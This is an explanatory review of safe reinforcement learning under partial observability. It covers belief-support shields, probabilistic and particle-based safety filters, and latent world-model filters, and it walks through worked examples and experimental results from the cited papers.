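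*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) sets the stricter requirement that every policy used in training satisfy the safety constraint, even though the state is hidden. It meets this requirement with a shield that tracks the belief support and removes unsafe actions before the agent can choose them. This requires knowing in advance which transitions and observations are possible.

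## Can unsafe actions be blocked while the agent acts?

A shield removes every action that could lead to harm, so it can prevent harm even before the agent has learned anything. If the state is hidden, the shield has to check each action against every state the agent might still be in, a set called the belief support.

### Updating a belief support by hand

After action a and observation o, a support B becomes

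B′ = { s′ : T(s, a, s′) > 0 for some s in B, and O(s′, a, o) > 0 }

The update depends only on which transitions and observations are possible. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, use a maze with 11 cells as an example. Cells 1 to 5 form a corridor from west to east. Passages lead south from cell 1 through 6 to 9, from cell 3 through 7 to 10, and from cell 5 through 8 to 11. The agent must reach cell 10 and never enter 9 or 11. It senses only the directions in which it can move, so cells 6, 7 and 8 look the same.

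Suppose the agent starts in one of these three cells, so its support is {6, 7, 8}. Going south could take it to 9 or 11. Going north takes it to 1, 3 or 5, which have different exits, so the next observation narrows the support to one cell. If the agent senses exits to the east and south, the support is {1}. Two steps east change the support to {2} and then {3}, and a step south changes it to {7}. The agent now senses the same thing it sensed at the start, but it can safely go south to the goal.

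| Support | Possible moves | Moves the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| {6, 7, 8} | North, south | North |
| {1} | East, south | East, south |
| {6} | North, south | North |
| {7} | North, south | North, south |

The shield allows the agent to go south from cell 1, although this leads away from the goal, because the agent can still turn back at cell 6.

### Winning supports

A belief is winning if some policy that starts from it enters a forbidden state with probability zero and reaches the goal with probability one. Under a given policy, the chance of entering a forbidden state is Σ b(s) p(s), where b(s) is the probability that the agent starts in state s and p(s) is the chance of entering a forbidden state from there. This sum is zero only if p(s) is zero for every state in the belief's support (the states where b(s) is positive), regardless of how large b(s) is. The same reasoning applies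 to reaching the goal with probability one, so two beliefs with the same support are either both winning or both not. For example, an agent that is 98% sure it is in cell 7 but considers cells 6 and 8 possible must go north, just like one that considers all three equally likely.

The exact transition probabilities don't matter either. Suppose every move in the maze sometimes fails and leaves the agent where it was. The agent can keep trying, so it still reaches the goal with probability one whether moves fail 1% or 99% of the time, although it takes longer when they fail more often.

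A shield allows an action only if every support that could follow is winning. Every winning support has at least one such action, so a shield that allows all such actions never leaves the agent stuck. But an agent could obey the shield and still walk back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever. Junges and colleagues prove that an agent obeying the shield reaches the goal if it is fair, meaning that it takes every allowed action infinitely often at each support it visits infinitely often. An agent that picks at random among all allowed actions is fair. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) uses the same winning supports to restrict online planners.

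### What the model must contain

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, prove what a designer has to know about the transitions to build a shield:

- If the agent only has to avoid forbidden states, the model must contain every transition that can really occur. It may contain others as well.
- If the agent also has to reach a goal, the model must contain exactly the transitions that can occur.

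Suppose that an agent going north from cell 6 occasionally slips south into cell 9. No move from cell 6 is then safe, so a correct shield would never let the agent enter cell 6. A shield computed from a model that omits the slip would let it enter. Suppose instead that the model has a gate between cells 3 and 7 that sticks but sometimes opens, while the real gate is locked. The shield still keeps the agent out of cells 9 and 11, but the agent never reaches the goal.

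Both theorems assume that the model describes observations correctly. If a sensor can miss a person but the model excludes that possibility, one false "clear" reading is enough to make the shield allow an unsafe action.

### The cost of computing a shield

Deciding whether a belief is winning is EXPTIME-complete, so it can be done in exponential time but provably not in polynomial time. The problem is hard because the number of supports can grow exponentially with the number of states. Allowing a small risk can make it even harder. According to *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (2015), no algorithm can decide in general whether some policy reaches a goal with at least a given probability below one, or even approximate the answer.

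Junges and colleagues avoid listing all the supports by first using a logic solver to search for a winning policy that depends only on the latest observation. Such a policy exists for the support {1, 5}. The agent walks inward, chooses east or west at random in cells 2 and 4, which look the same, and goes south in cells 3 and 7. No such policy exists for {6, 8}, because the agent has to go north there but south in cell 7, which looks the same. The algorithm therefore adds the first policy to the model as a single new action. From {6, 8}, the agent can then go north and take that action, so the solver adds {6, 8} to the winning supports.

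The algorithm repeats this until the solver finds nothing new. Every support it finds is winning, but it may miss some, and then the shield blocks safe actions. The algorithm can handle models with billions of supports.

### Violations with and without a shield

Carr and colleagues trained agents in six grid domains. In one, a rover has to cross a grid without running out of fuel, and in another, an agent has to escape from a faster robot. The models have between 37 and 5,976 states, and computing a shield took between 2 and 167 seconds. The table shows the results for REINFORCE, a basic learning method that makes actions more likely if they led to high returns. Each number is an average over the six domains of how many episodes out of 5,000 contained a violation. (The paper's caption calls them violations per episode, but also states that an episode can contain at most one.)

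| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, 63% of training episodes and 20% of later ones contained a violation, compared with none when a shield was used. The theorems guarantee this result because the researchers had the correct transitions for these simulated domains. It confirms that the software works, but it doesn't show how well shields built from a faulty model would perform.

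The researchers also tested removing the shield after 1,000 episodes. After sudden removal, nearly half of the remaining 4,000 training episodes contained a violation, probably because the agent had never experienced the penalties the shield had prevented. With gradual removal, the shield's probability of being active fell from 1 to 0, so the agent could learn from an occasional penalty. Five violations in 5,000 episodes is a low rate, but it comes with no guarantee. Carr and colleagues suggest removing the shield when a violation is unfortunate but not critical for safety.

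Giving an unshielded agent the belief support as an extra input did not ensure safety. The support shows where the agent may be, but the agent still has to learn by trial which actions are dangerous there. In a maze with traps, one unshielded agent that was unsure of its position valued going south at 784 and its next best move at 733. It went south twice and hit a trap. It had valued going south most highly because good outcomes from some possible positions outweighed the collision from others. Even when the input also listed the actions a shield would allow, an unshielded agent collected far less reward than a shielded agent with only ordinary observations.

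A shield can also speed up learning. In the same maze, an agent that moved at random hit a trap after about 12 steps on average, while one that chose at random among the allowed moves reached the exit after about 47. The shield barely improved the reward in Evade, the domain with the faster robot. It seldom blocked a move there, and the moves it blocked would rarely have led to a collision. An agent moving at random reached the goal in about 1% of episodes without the shield and 8% with it. In the fuel domain, the unshielded agent did better than the shielded one when episodes were very short, because it risked running out of fuel and often reached the goal in time.

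### Building a shield in parts

To reduce the computation that shields require, *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* divides the model into parts, such as the four quarters of a grid. Each part also includes, as end points, the states one step outside it. Each part has its own shield, and the agent may take an action only if every shield allows it. The paper proves that no allowed action leads to a forbidden state if the parts together cover every state and every possible start.

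| Problem | States in the full model | Time for a single shield | Time for a shield in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, grid size 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 1,504 s |
| Evade, grid size 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Intercept, grid size 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 450 s |
| Intercept, grid size 16 | 49,235 | Not finished | 4,601 s |

The paper claims to handle environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods could, but the largest increase with a known size in these results is about fivefold, from 9,690 to 49,235 states.

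The proof also doesn't guarantee that the agent will always have an allowed action. Suppose the agent may be in either of two cells, in different parts of the grid, and only a move east is safe in one and only a move west in the other. Each part's shield allows only the move that is safe in its own cell, so together they block every move. A single shield for the whole model would have blocked the earlier action that led to this situation. In the experiments, agents with a separate shield for each part had no violations and reached the goal in 75% of training episodes, compared with 90% for agents with a single shield. After training, both reached it in 95% of episodes.

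### Learning a shield from accidents

If nobody knows in advance which actions are dangerous, an agent can record its accidents and avoid repeating them. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) describes an agent that keeps a table of every state-action pair that turned out to be catastrophic and blocks those pairs from then on. The agent still has to make each mistake once before it can be blocked, so the number of accidents is limited only by the number of catastrophic pairs.

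The method needs a finite set of distinct states and a table small enough to store. The agent must also be told immediately which action was catastrophic, which may not be the last one before the accident. For example, if a car enters a road where a crash is unavoidable, the catastrophic action was entering the road. Shperberg and colleagues suggest that a simulator or accident investigators could supply this information.

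The shield was tested on a grid where some tiles may be covered in lava. About 94% of episodes have no lava, but the lava can be arranged in roughly 2 × 10²⁵ ways. With one agent, only the shielded learner found the best policy, and it never repeated a mistake. Every other method repeated at least one within the first 200 episodes. Two risk-averse learners made fewer mistakes overall, but only because they hardly moved. When ten agents shared one table, they found the best policy about ten times faster than ten agents with separate tables.

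The agents couldn't see the lava, but they received a code that identified its arrangement, though the rarest arrangements shared a single code. The code removed most of the difficulty of a hidden state. The robot at the solid door has no such code. It can't tell whether someone is there, so an entry that forbids opening the door when someone is there is useless to it. If the table listed readings instead of states, a single collision after two "clear" readings would permanently rule out opening the door after those readings, even though opening it then is safe more than 99% of the time.

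Another way to learn a shield is to estimate the transitions from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this from samples, even when the possible transitions aren't known in advance, but it requires a visible state.

### Allowing a small risk

A shield based on supports never lets the robot open the solid door. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, show that such a shield can be too cautious to use. They assume known transition probabilities and estimate the sensor's error rates from labelled data. Each estimated error rate has a confidence interval, so the same history is compatible with a set of beliefs. Their shield allows an action only if its probability of being safe is at least β under every belief in the set.

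Suppose an engineer tests the door sensor 100 times with a person present and 100 times without, and it is right 80 times in each case. The 95% confidence interval for each accuracy is 0.708 to 0.873, and the shield has to use the lower bound.

| Readings | Probability of a person if accuracy is exactly 0.8 | Highest probability within the intervals |
|---|---|---|
| One "clear" | 0.027 | 0.044 |
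| Two "clear" | 0.0069 | 0.019 |
| Three "clear" | 0.0017 | 0.0077 |

With β = 0.99, the robot needs three "clear" readings instead of two. Both intervals contain the true accuracy with at least 90% probability, and the shield's guarantee depends on this.

The exact set of possible beliefs becomes more complicated with every observation. Scarbro and Mangal therefore enclose it in a simpler, larger set, which can make the shield stricter but never less safe. This version is practical only for smaller models. A faster version samples beliefs instead, but it doesn't provide the same guarantee.

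### Correcting actions in continuous problems

A robot that moves continuously has infinitely many possible positions and actions, so a shield can't list them. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) instead uses a safety filter, which changes the proposed action as little as it can. The paper represents the belief by many particles, each a guess at the true state. Between measurements, each particle moves as the robot would from that state. After a measurement, resampling favours particles consistent with the measurement.

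The safety margin h(x) is positive where the robot is safe and negative where it isn't. The method uses a barrier function, B = 1/h, which grows without limit as the margin approaches zero. For a robot moving in one dimension with dx = (f(x) + g(x)u) dt + σ dW, where u is the action and dW a random disturbance, the condition on each particle is

B′(x) (f(x) + g(x)u) + ½σ² B″(x) ≤ α(h(x))

The left side is the expected rate at which B grows. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, so the limit on B's growth tightens as the particle gets closer to danger. Suppose the robot directly controls its speed (f = 0 and g = 1) and must stay below x = 10, with σ = 0.01 and α(h) = h. The condition then becomes u ≤ h³ − 0.0001/h. If the particle is 1 unit from the boundary, the robot can move towards the boundary at a speed of at most about 1. At 0.5 units the limit is about 0.12, and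 at 0.1 units it is zero. If the particle is any closer, the robot must move away from the boundary.

All the particles share one action, so the filter solves

minimise ‖u − u₀‖ subject to the condition for each retained particle

where u₀ is the proposed action. This is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, which a computer can solve many times per second. The filter may ignore the few particles that have come closest to danger since the last measurement. With 1,000 particles and a permitted risk δ of 1%, it must retain 991. The conditions on the retained particles keep enough of the next belief inside the safe region.

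### What the filter guarantees

Vahs and colleagues prove that if the program always has a solution between two measurements, the true state stays safe throughout that interval with probability at least 1 − δ. Over M intervals, the bound is (1 − δ)ᴹ. With δ = 1% and five measurements per second, the bound falls to about 61% after ten seconds. In a simulation where the robot can find its position only by bumping into walls, δ had to be 10% for the robot to move at all. The guaranteed probability of safety over a full ten-second run is then only 0.5%, although 97% of runs were safe at several of the settings tested.

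To limit the total risk to δₐ, the designer can set the risk per interval to

δ = 1 − (1 − δₐ)^(1/M)

For a total risk of 1% over 50 intervals, the permitted risk per interval is about 0.02%, which requires nearly 5,000 particles. The paper prints δₐ where the formula should have 1 − δₐ. As printed, the formula would permit a risk of 8.8% per interval and guarantee only a 1% chance of staying safe for the whole run, instead of 99%.

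The proof assumes that the particles are independent samples from the true belief, which is only approximately correct. It also requires that a measurement never turn an acceptable belief into an unacceptable one. Vahs and colleagues did not see this happen in their tests, but an unfavorable measurement, such as an "occupied" reading at the solid door, can cause it. The program may also have no solution, for example if some particles are safe only when the robot moves left and others only when it moves right.

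### Gathering information

A filter can keep a lost robot safe by keeping it still. Vahs and colleagues therefore add a separate controller that reduces uncertainty. It uses a Lyapunov function W(b), which is positive while the belief is too spread out and at most zero once the robot's position is known precisely enough. Of the actions that satisfy

E[ W(next belief) ] ≤ c W(b), with c between 0 and 1

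the controller picks the one closest to what the robot would do if it simply headed for the goal. The safety filter then corrects this action if necessary. Reinforcement learning supplies W, as the negative of a value function trained with a reward for reducing uncertainty. The proof that this works applies to the exact optimal value function, which training only approximates.

Vahs and colleagues tested the parts separately in two simulated problems. In a version of LightDark, the robot has to reach the middle of a line without crossing a boundary, but its sensor is most accurate at that boundary. In the Antenna problem, the robot moves in a plane and measures only its distance from an antenna. The table gives percentages of 100 runs.

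| Controller | LightDark: safe | LightDark: safe and reached goal | Antenna: safe | Antenna: safe and reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head for the goal | 100 | 51 | 37 | 33 |
| With the safety filter | 100 | 51 | 98 | 5 |
| With information gathering | 3 | 3 | 41 | 40 |
| With both | 100 | 99 | 98 | 95 |

In the Antenna problem, the filter alone made the robot safe but nearly useless. In LightDark, information gathering alone sent the robot across the boundary in 97 of 100 runs. Constrained tree search succeeded in at most 56% of LightDark runs and in no Antenna runs, but it was solving a different problem, one that limits expected cost.

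The two controllers can also conflict. In the wall-bumping problem, one robot stopped permanently because every move towards the goal would have taken too many particles through the unsafe region. Vahs and colleagues had the robot switch to the action that reduced W fastest if W had not fallen for a second. This freed the robot in their example, but they don't prove that it always will.

How strongly the robot seeks information also affects its safety. When c rose from 0.9 to 0.99 in the same problem, the robot could put off finding its position. Its average path shortened from 7.4 to 4.4 metres, but the share of safe runs fell from 97% to 87%, even with the filter active.

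The researchers also ran the system on a floating robot that simulates weightlessness and detects its position only by hitting walls. With 8,000 particles, the filter corrected the robot's actions 50 times per second. In one test, the robot bumped into the top wall to locate itself more precisely, passed through a narrow corridor, and bumped into a wall again before it could be sure of reaching its repair station.

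## What happens when the observations miss what the constraint is about?

The floating robot's filter could keep thousands of guesses about the robot's position because its designers had made position a variable in the model. All the beliefs described so far are likewise distributions over variables that someone chose in advance. A robot that acts from camera images usually relies instead on a world model that learns a latent state from recorded images. If the images don't show a quantity, such as the temperature of a pan, the latent state may not represent it.

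Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, call the first situation a known unknown and the second an unknown unknown. The person behind the solid door is a known unknown because the robot has a belief about whether someone is there. If the robot's latent state could not represent people, it would have no such belief to update, and a safety filter based on that latent state could not account for them.

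### Building a safety filter on a world model

Some failures are easy to recognise in a picture but hard to describe with equations, such as spilling sweets from an open bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a safety filter for such cases from four learned parts:

- An encoder turns each observation into a latent state z.
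- A dynamics model predicts the next latent state z′ from z and an action.
- A failure classifier ℓ(z) gives a negative number if a failure is visible and a positive number otherwise. It learns from recorded images that people have labelled.
- A safety value V(z) estimates the lowest classifier output the robot will meet from z onwards if it does its best to avoid failure.

The safety value V comes from the discounted safety Bellman equation of Fisac and colleagues, applied to latent states, and here positive values mean safe. The classifier recognises only failures that have already happened, while V is also meant to be negative when a failure has become unavoidable. In one simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. V was negative by step 14, when the neighbouring blocks began to tip, and the classifier reported a failure at step 28, when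 they had fallen.

Reinforcement learning computes V and a fallback policy from sequences that the world model generates, so this stage of training causes no real spills. In use, the filter predicts the latent state that a proposed action would lead to. If V at that state is above a small threshold, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, the fallback policy takes over.

Using the latent state instead of the true state reduces safety only slightly when the images show everything that matters. In a simulated driving task, the fallback policy avoided an obstacle from 240 of 250 starting positions using camera images and the car's heading, compared with 246 for a policy that used the true state. In the block task, the filter cut the share of runs with a fallen block from 36% to 20%. On a real robot arm, Nakamura and colleagues trained a policy to pick up a bag of Skittles by the wrong end. The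 policy spilled some in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and in three of those four runs it spilled only one sweet.

The same filter failed to prevent spills from bags of M&Ms, which are stiffer. The filter can protect only against outcomes that the world model can predict, and the model's training recordings included 150 Skittles spills but no M&Ms. The filter also has no formal guarantee, because any of the four parts may be wrong.

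### Wax and rice

Kim and colleagues distinguish two ways in which partial observability can undermine such a filter. In an estimation gap, the observations don't show whether the robot is violating the constraint now. In a prediction gap, the observations show a violation once it has happened but aren't enough to predict it.

In an experiment designed to create an estimation gap, a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate. The wax had to stay at or below 72 °C. The task policy left the pan where it was, so the filter had to lift it in time. One filter used a colour camera, and the other also used a thermal camera. In 20 trials, the filter with the thermal camera lifted the pan every time, while the colour-only filter failed to lift it in 17 (85%).

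To test the prediction gap, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A camera shows spilled rice clearly, but it can't show beforehand whether the bottle contains any. In 50 trials with a full bottle and no filtering, the camera-only model assigned a spill probability below 20% to more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor in the gripper did so only once.

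The colour-only filter failed partly because it reacted too late and partly because its world model made poor predictions. When Kim and colleagues tested the world models on recorded wax trajectories, the colour-only model predicted overheating in about 17% of the cases where the wax stayed safe, compared with 0.4% for the model with thermal images. In one example, it predicted that lifting the pan would make the wax overheat. Training a fallback policy on such predictions does little to teach it to lift the pan.

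In one simulation, a vehicle sits in a hot zone and must leave before it overheats, but burn marks become visible in the colour image only after it has left. The filter trained with thermal images drove the vehicle out in time. The colour-only filter kept it in the zone, where it overheated without the camera ever showing any damage.

### Measuring what an observation reveals

To detect an estimation gap before using a robot, Kim and colleagues measure how much an observation X reduces uncertainty about the safety label Y. The measure is the mutual information, which they divide by the initial uncertainty so that it lies between 0 and 1:

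I(Y; X) / H(Y) = 1 − H(Y | X) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, a standard measure of uncertainty, and H(Y | X) is the average entropy that remains after the observation. At the solid door, the entropy is 0.469 bits before the robot looks and averages 0.364 bits after one look, so one look removes 22% of the uncertainty on average. Accuracy can be misleading here because guessing "clear" every time is right 90% of the time but never finds anyone.

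The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is hard to compute for images, so the researchers train a simple classifier on the encoder's output and use its average prediction error (the cross-entropy) instead. The cross-entropy is never lower than H(Y | X), so the result is a lower bound on the information. The table also gives the balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on safe and unsafe cases.

| Task and sensor | Uncertainty removed | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
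|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour camera | 0.22 | 87% | 63% |
| Wax, thermal camera | 0.80 | 97% | 98% |
| Rice, colour camera | 0.96 | 99% | 99% |
| Rice, touch sensor | 0.22 | 84% | 69% |

The colour camera scores 0.96 on rice, even though the camera-only model predicted spills badly, because the test covers only what is happening now. Kim and colleagues check for a prediction gap by having each model predict 16 steps ahead and comparing the predictions with what happened. The two models were almost equally accurate over all the rice recordings, but where they disagreed, the model with touch was right about 75% of the time.

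The mutual-information test requires labels, which makes it less useful for finding problems that nobody has anticipated. In the wax task, the labels came from the thermal camera, so someone had to know that temperature mattered, and measure it, before the test could show that the colour camera missed it.

### Training with a sensor the robot will not have

The obvious remedy for an estimation gap is to give the robot the missing sensor. Kim and colleagues also tried using the thermal camera only in training. In this method, the world model receives colour images but is trained to reconstruct both the colour and the thermal image. Like PIGDreamer, the method relies on privileged information.

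| World model | Pans lifted in 20 trials | Thermal brightness when the filter stepped in |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 3 | 0.59 ± 0.30 |
| Colour input, thermal images in training | 20 | 0.52 ± 0.21 |
| Colour and thermal input | 20 | 0.70 ± 0.07 |

A brightness above 0.75 counts as overheating. The filter with thermal input intervened shortly before that point. The filter trained with thermal images but using only the colour camera also lifted the pan every time, though earlier on average and at much more variable temperatures.

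Training with thermal images can't add information to a colour image. The new encoder's mutual-information score was 0.15, no better than before. The improvement was in predicting the effects of actions, as the model could now learn that lifting the pan cools the wax, even though it still couldn't estimate the wax's temperature. If a robot only has to lift a pan, the filter does little harm by intervening early, but it would be useless to a cook who needs the wax at 70 °C.

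With 20 successes in 20 trials, the true success rate could still be as low as 80% at 95% confidence. The reported results are also for the best version of each filter saved during training, so a filter from a single training run might do worse.

### Setting a threshold from recorded spills

To address the prediction gap, Kim and colleagues change how cautiously the filter uses the world model, without changing the model itself. The filter accepts a sequence of actions only if the highest spill probability the model predicts along the way is below a threshold. They set this threshold by conformal calibration on recorded failures.

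The researchers wanted the filter to accept at most 12% of spills. They took 50 action sequences that had caused a spill, noted the highest spill probability predicted for each, and used the sixth-lowest of these 50 numbers as the threshold. If a new spill arises in the same way as the recorded ones, its number is equally likely to have any rank among the 51. The filter accepts the new spill only if its number is among the lowest six, which has a probability of at most 6/51, or about 12%.

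This argument holds even if the model is poor. A poor model gives many real spills a low probability, so calibration produces a very low threshold. The filter therefore also refuses many harmless pours. The threshold was 0.02 for the camera-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch.

| Model | Full bottle: spilled | Empty bottle: pour allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 14% | 18% |
| Camera and touch | 14% | 60% |

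Each figure comes from 50 trials. Both filters let through about as many spills as intended, although 7 spills in 50 trials are compatible with a true spill rate of up to 27%. The camera-only filter could hardly tell an empty bottle from a full one, so it allowed pouring from the empty one almost as rarely.

The guarantee limits the chance that the filter accepts a sequence that would cause a spill, but a large share of the accepted sequences can still cause one. If half of all bottles were full, at these rates 44% of the pours allowed by the camera-only filter would be spills, compared with 19% for the filter with touch. The guarantee also requires new spills to resemble the recorded ones, which they may not if the policy, the bottle or the rice changes.

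Conformal calibration also gives no guarantee about quantities it wasn't applied to. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user define a failure by showing the robot a picture of it, and calibrates how similar a latent state must be to the picture to count as a failure. The filter then applies the same threshold to its learned safety value, which the guarantee doesn't cover. A picture is also a poor way to specify a limit on something it doesn't show, such as the temperature of wax.

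### How many safe actions must a filter refuse?

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, prove a lower bound on how much these filters refuse safe actions. Suppose an action is safe in one state and dangerous in another, and the encoder gives both states the same latent state. A filter that decides from only the latent state and the action must treat the two cases alike, so it is wrong in one of them. If it refuses the action where it is dangerous, it also refuses it where it is safe.

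Latent states are lists of continuous numbers, so two recorded states are almost never identical. Mootz and colleagues therefore group similar latent states and similar actions into cells and consider filters that make one decision per cell. They call an action that led to a failure a hazard, and define the overlap as the share of safe recorded actions that fall in a cell with at least one hazard.

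Suppose a robot with a camera has opened 100 glass doors and 100 solid doors. A person stood behind one in ten doors of each kind.

| Cell | Safe openings | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Glass door, nobody visible | 90 | 0 |
| Glass door, person visible | 0 | 10 |
| Solid door | 90 | 10 |

To refuse every hazard, the filter has to refuse the second and third cells. It then refuses 90 of the 180 safe openings, so the overlap is 50%.

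The general proof works in the same way. Let cell j contain aⱼ safe actions and bⱼ hazards. A filter that refuses every hazard must refuse every cell in which bⱼ is at least 1, so the share of safe actions it refuses is at least

(sum of aⱼ over cells with bⱼ ≥ 1) / (sum of aⱼ over all cells)

which is the overlap. A filter that refuses exactly these cells reaches this minimum, so the bound can't be improved. A shield works on a similar principle when it blocks an action because of a single dangerous state in the belief support.

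Now suppose the encoder keeps the type of door but drops whether someone is behind the glass. The first two cells merge into one with 90 safe openings and 10 hazards, and the overlap rises to 100%. The sensor and the encoder each account for half of the overlap. A different encoder could recover whether someone is behind the glass from the same images and bring the overlap back to 50%. Lowering it further would require another sensor, because the camera can't see through a solid door.

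### Where should the safety labels go?

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three existing ways of training a filter. In their simulation, a planner steers a ball through a U-shaped maze with a block at a random position. The block appears only in the camera images, while the ball's position and speed are also available as numbers. Hazards are actions that make the ball hit a wall or the block, either immediately or while it brakes afterwards. The first method trains a classifier on the latent state of an ordinary world model. The second also uses the safety labels to train the world model. The third leaves the world model unchanged and trains a separate encoder only on the safety labels.

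The researchers then trained a classifier on each latent state and set its threshold by conformal calibration so that it accepted about 2% of hazards.

| Design | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

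The calibrated filters can refuse fewer safe actions than the overlap because they accept a few hazards and don't have to treat everything in a cell alike. With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter. The share of episodes that ended in a collision with the block fell from 11% to 1%, and wall collisions fell from 37% to 6%. The other two filters prevented more wall collisions, but they often stopped the planner before it reached the goal.

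The most worrying result is that the filter on the ordinary world model accepted about 15% of the hazards caused by the block, even though it met its 2% target over all hazards. To find out why, the researchers simulated 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, so that the same action was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The ordinary world model gave both scenes practically the same latent state, and its filter made the same decision in both every time. The filter on the separate encoder made the right decision in both scenes in 86% of pairs. Since the block was visible in the images, the failure was in the ordinary world model's encoder rather than the camera.

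The overlap depends on cell size. With 50 groups of latent states instead of 100, the separate encoder's overlap was 52–54%, and with 200 it was 37%, though it remained the lowest of the three. Refusals also depend on how easily a classifier can learn from its input. A classifier that received the true state, including the block's position, refused 26% of safe actions, more than the one on the separate encoder. The comparison covers only one maze and one world model. The 2% guarantee comes from calibration on random actions, so it doesn't extend to the actions a planner chooses.

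### Can a monitor notice that something is missing?

An earlier paper, *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026), proves that it can be impossible to detect missing information while the robot is running, for example by checking whether the world model's predictions come true. In one of its examples, a cart balances a pole and must stay within two metres of the middle of its track. The encoder keeps the pole's angle and angular speed but drops the cart's position and speed.

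Without friction, the pole's motion doesn't depend on the cart's position or velocity, so the latent state is enough to predict the next latent state exactly. Two simulated runs began with the pole at the same angle. In the first, the cart started at rest in the middle of the track. In the second, it started 1.5 metres from the middle, moving outwards. The latent states and the controller's commands were identical in both runs, but the first cart left the track after 9.0 seconds and the second after 1.8 seconds, at the opposite end. Any monitor that uses only the latent states and commands must give the same output in both runs, so it can't warn that one of them is about to fail.

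Safety can sometimes still be guaranteed if the hidden quantity stays within bounds. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a barrier function on the latent state keeps the real system safe if the world model's error is small enough. Mootz and colleagues add a second margin, the fibre defect, which is the largest drop in true safety from a reference state to any other reachable state with the same latent state. In one of their examples, the latent safety value is 0.5 and the fibre defect is 0.4, so the true safety margin is at least 0.1.

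A finite margin can still be too large to use. The wax can't get hotter than the hotplate, but if the hotplate is above 72 °C, a margin that covers every possible wax temperature would mean never putting the pan on it.

Prediction error was also a poor guide to which encoders were adequate. Mootz and colleagues trained 60 encoders for the cart and pole, and required half of them to make the cart's position recoverable from the latent state. This requirement cut the typical estimated fibre defect from 0.80 to 0.03, although prediction error was slightly higher on average. The estimated safety bound was usable for 29 of the 30 encoders with the requirement and for none of the 29 without it that the researchers could evaluate. These are estimates from samples, and the encoders received the true state as input, which a robot with a camera doesn't have.

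### Treating uncertainty as a failure

A world model can also be wrong about things its sensors do show, because its training data didn't cover them. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car whose training data never included driving into a certain forbidden region. When the world model predicted what would happen there, the predicted images showed the car jumping to a safe place. A filter based on these predictions would classify the region as safe.

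Their remedy is to train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much the predictions differ. If the difference is above a threshold, the filter counts the predicted state as a failure, even if the classifier labels it safe. The fallback policy therefore also learns to avoid situations that the model can't predict. They tested this from 1,000 starting positions on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three.

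| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Latent safety filter with uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The uncertainty-aware filter had a third fewer failures than the ordinary one, but it ran out of time more often and overrode the task policy 38% of the time, compared with 7% for the ordinary filter. It also reduced failures on a real robot arm playing Jenga when the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had made the tower collapse.

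Conformal calibration also sets the threshold here, but the guarantee is different. In the rice task, calibrating on recorded spills limited how many dangerous sequences the filter accepted. Seo and colleagues have no examples of situations outside their data, so they calibrate on ordinary recordings. This limits how often the filter raises a false alarm, but it doesn't guarantee that the filter detects a new situation.

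The method is not designed to find missing variables either. It separates disagreement between the networks from randomness that they all predict. The researchers attribute this randomness partly to partial observability, but the filter reacts only to the disagreement. Networks trained only on colour images of wax could therefore agree closely and still have no information about its temperature.

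Disagreement among the networks can be misleading even about the model's own errors. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found that, in four simulated control tasks, disagreement was a good sign of uncertainty about a single step but not of the error that builds up over many steps. In long predictions, the latent states tended to drift back to familiar regions, where the networks agreed, while the predictions moved further from what really happened.

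*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) therefore uses the error the robot can observe, which is the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one the encoder computes from the new image. The filter searches a region around its next prediction for the lowest safety value, and the region grows when recent errors have been large. In one simulation, a car entered a slippery zone and moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The disagreement score stayed below its threshold until the car crashed. In the run with the new filter, the observed error rose at once and the filter steered the car away in time.

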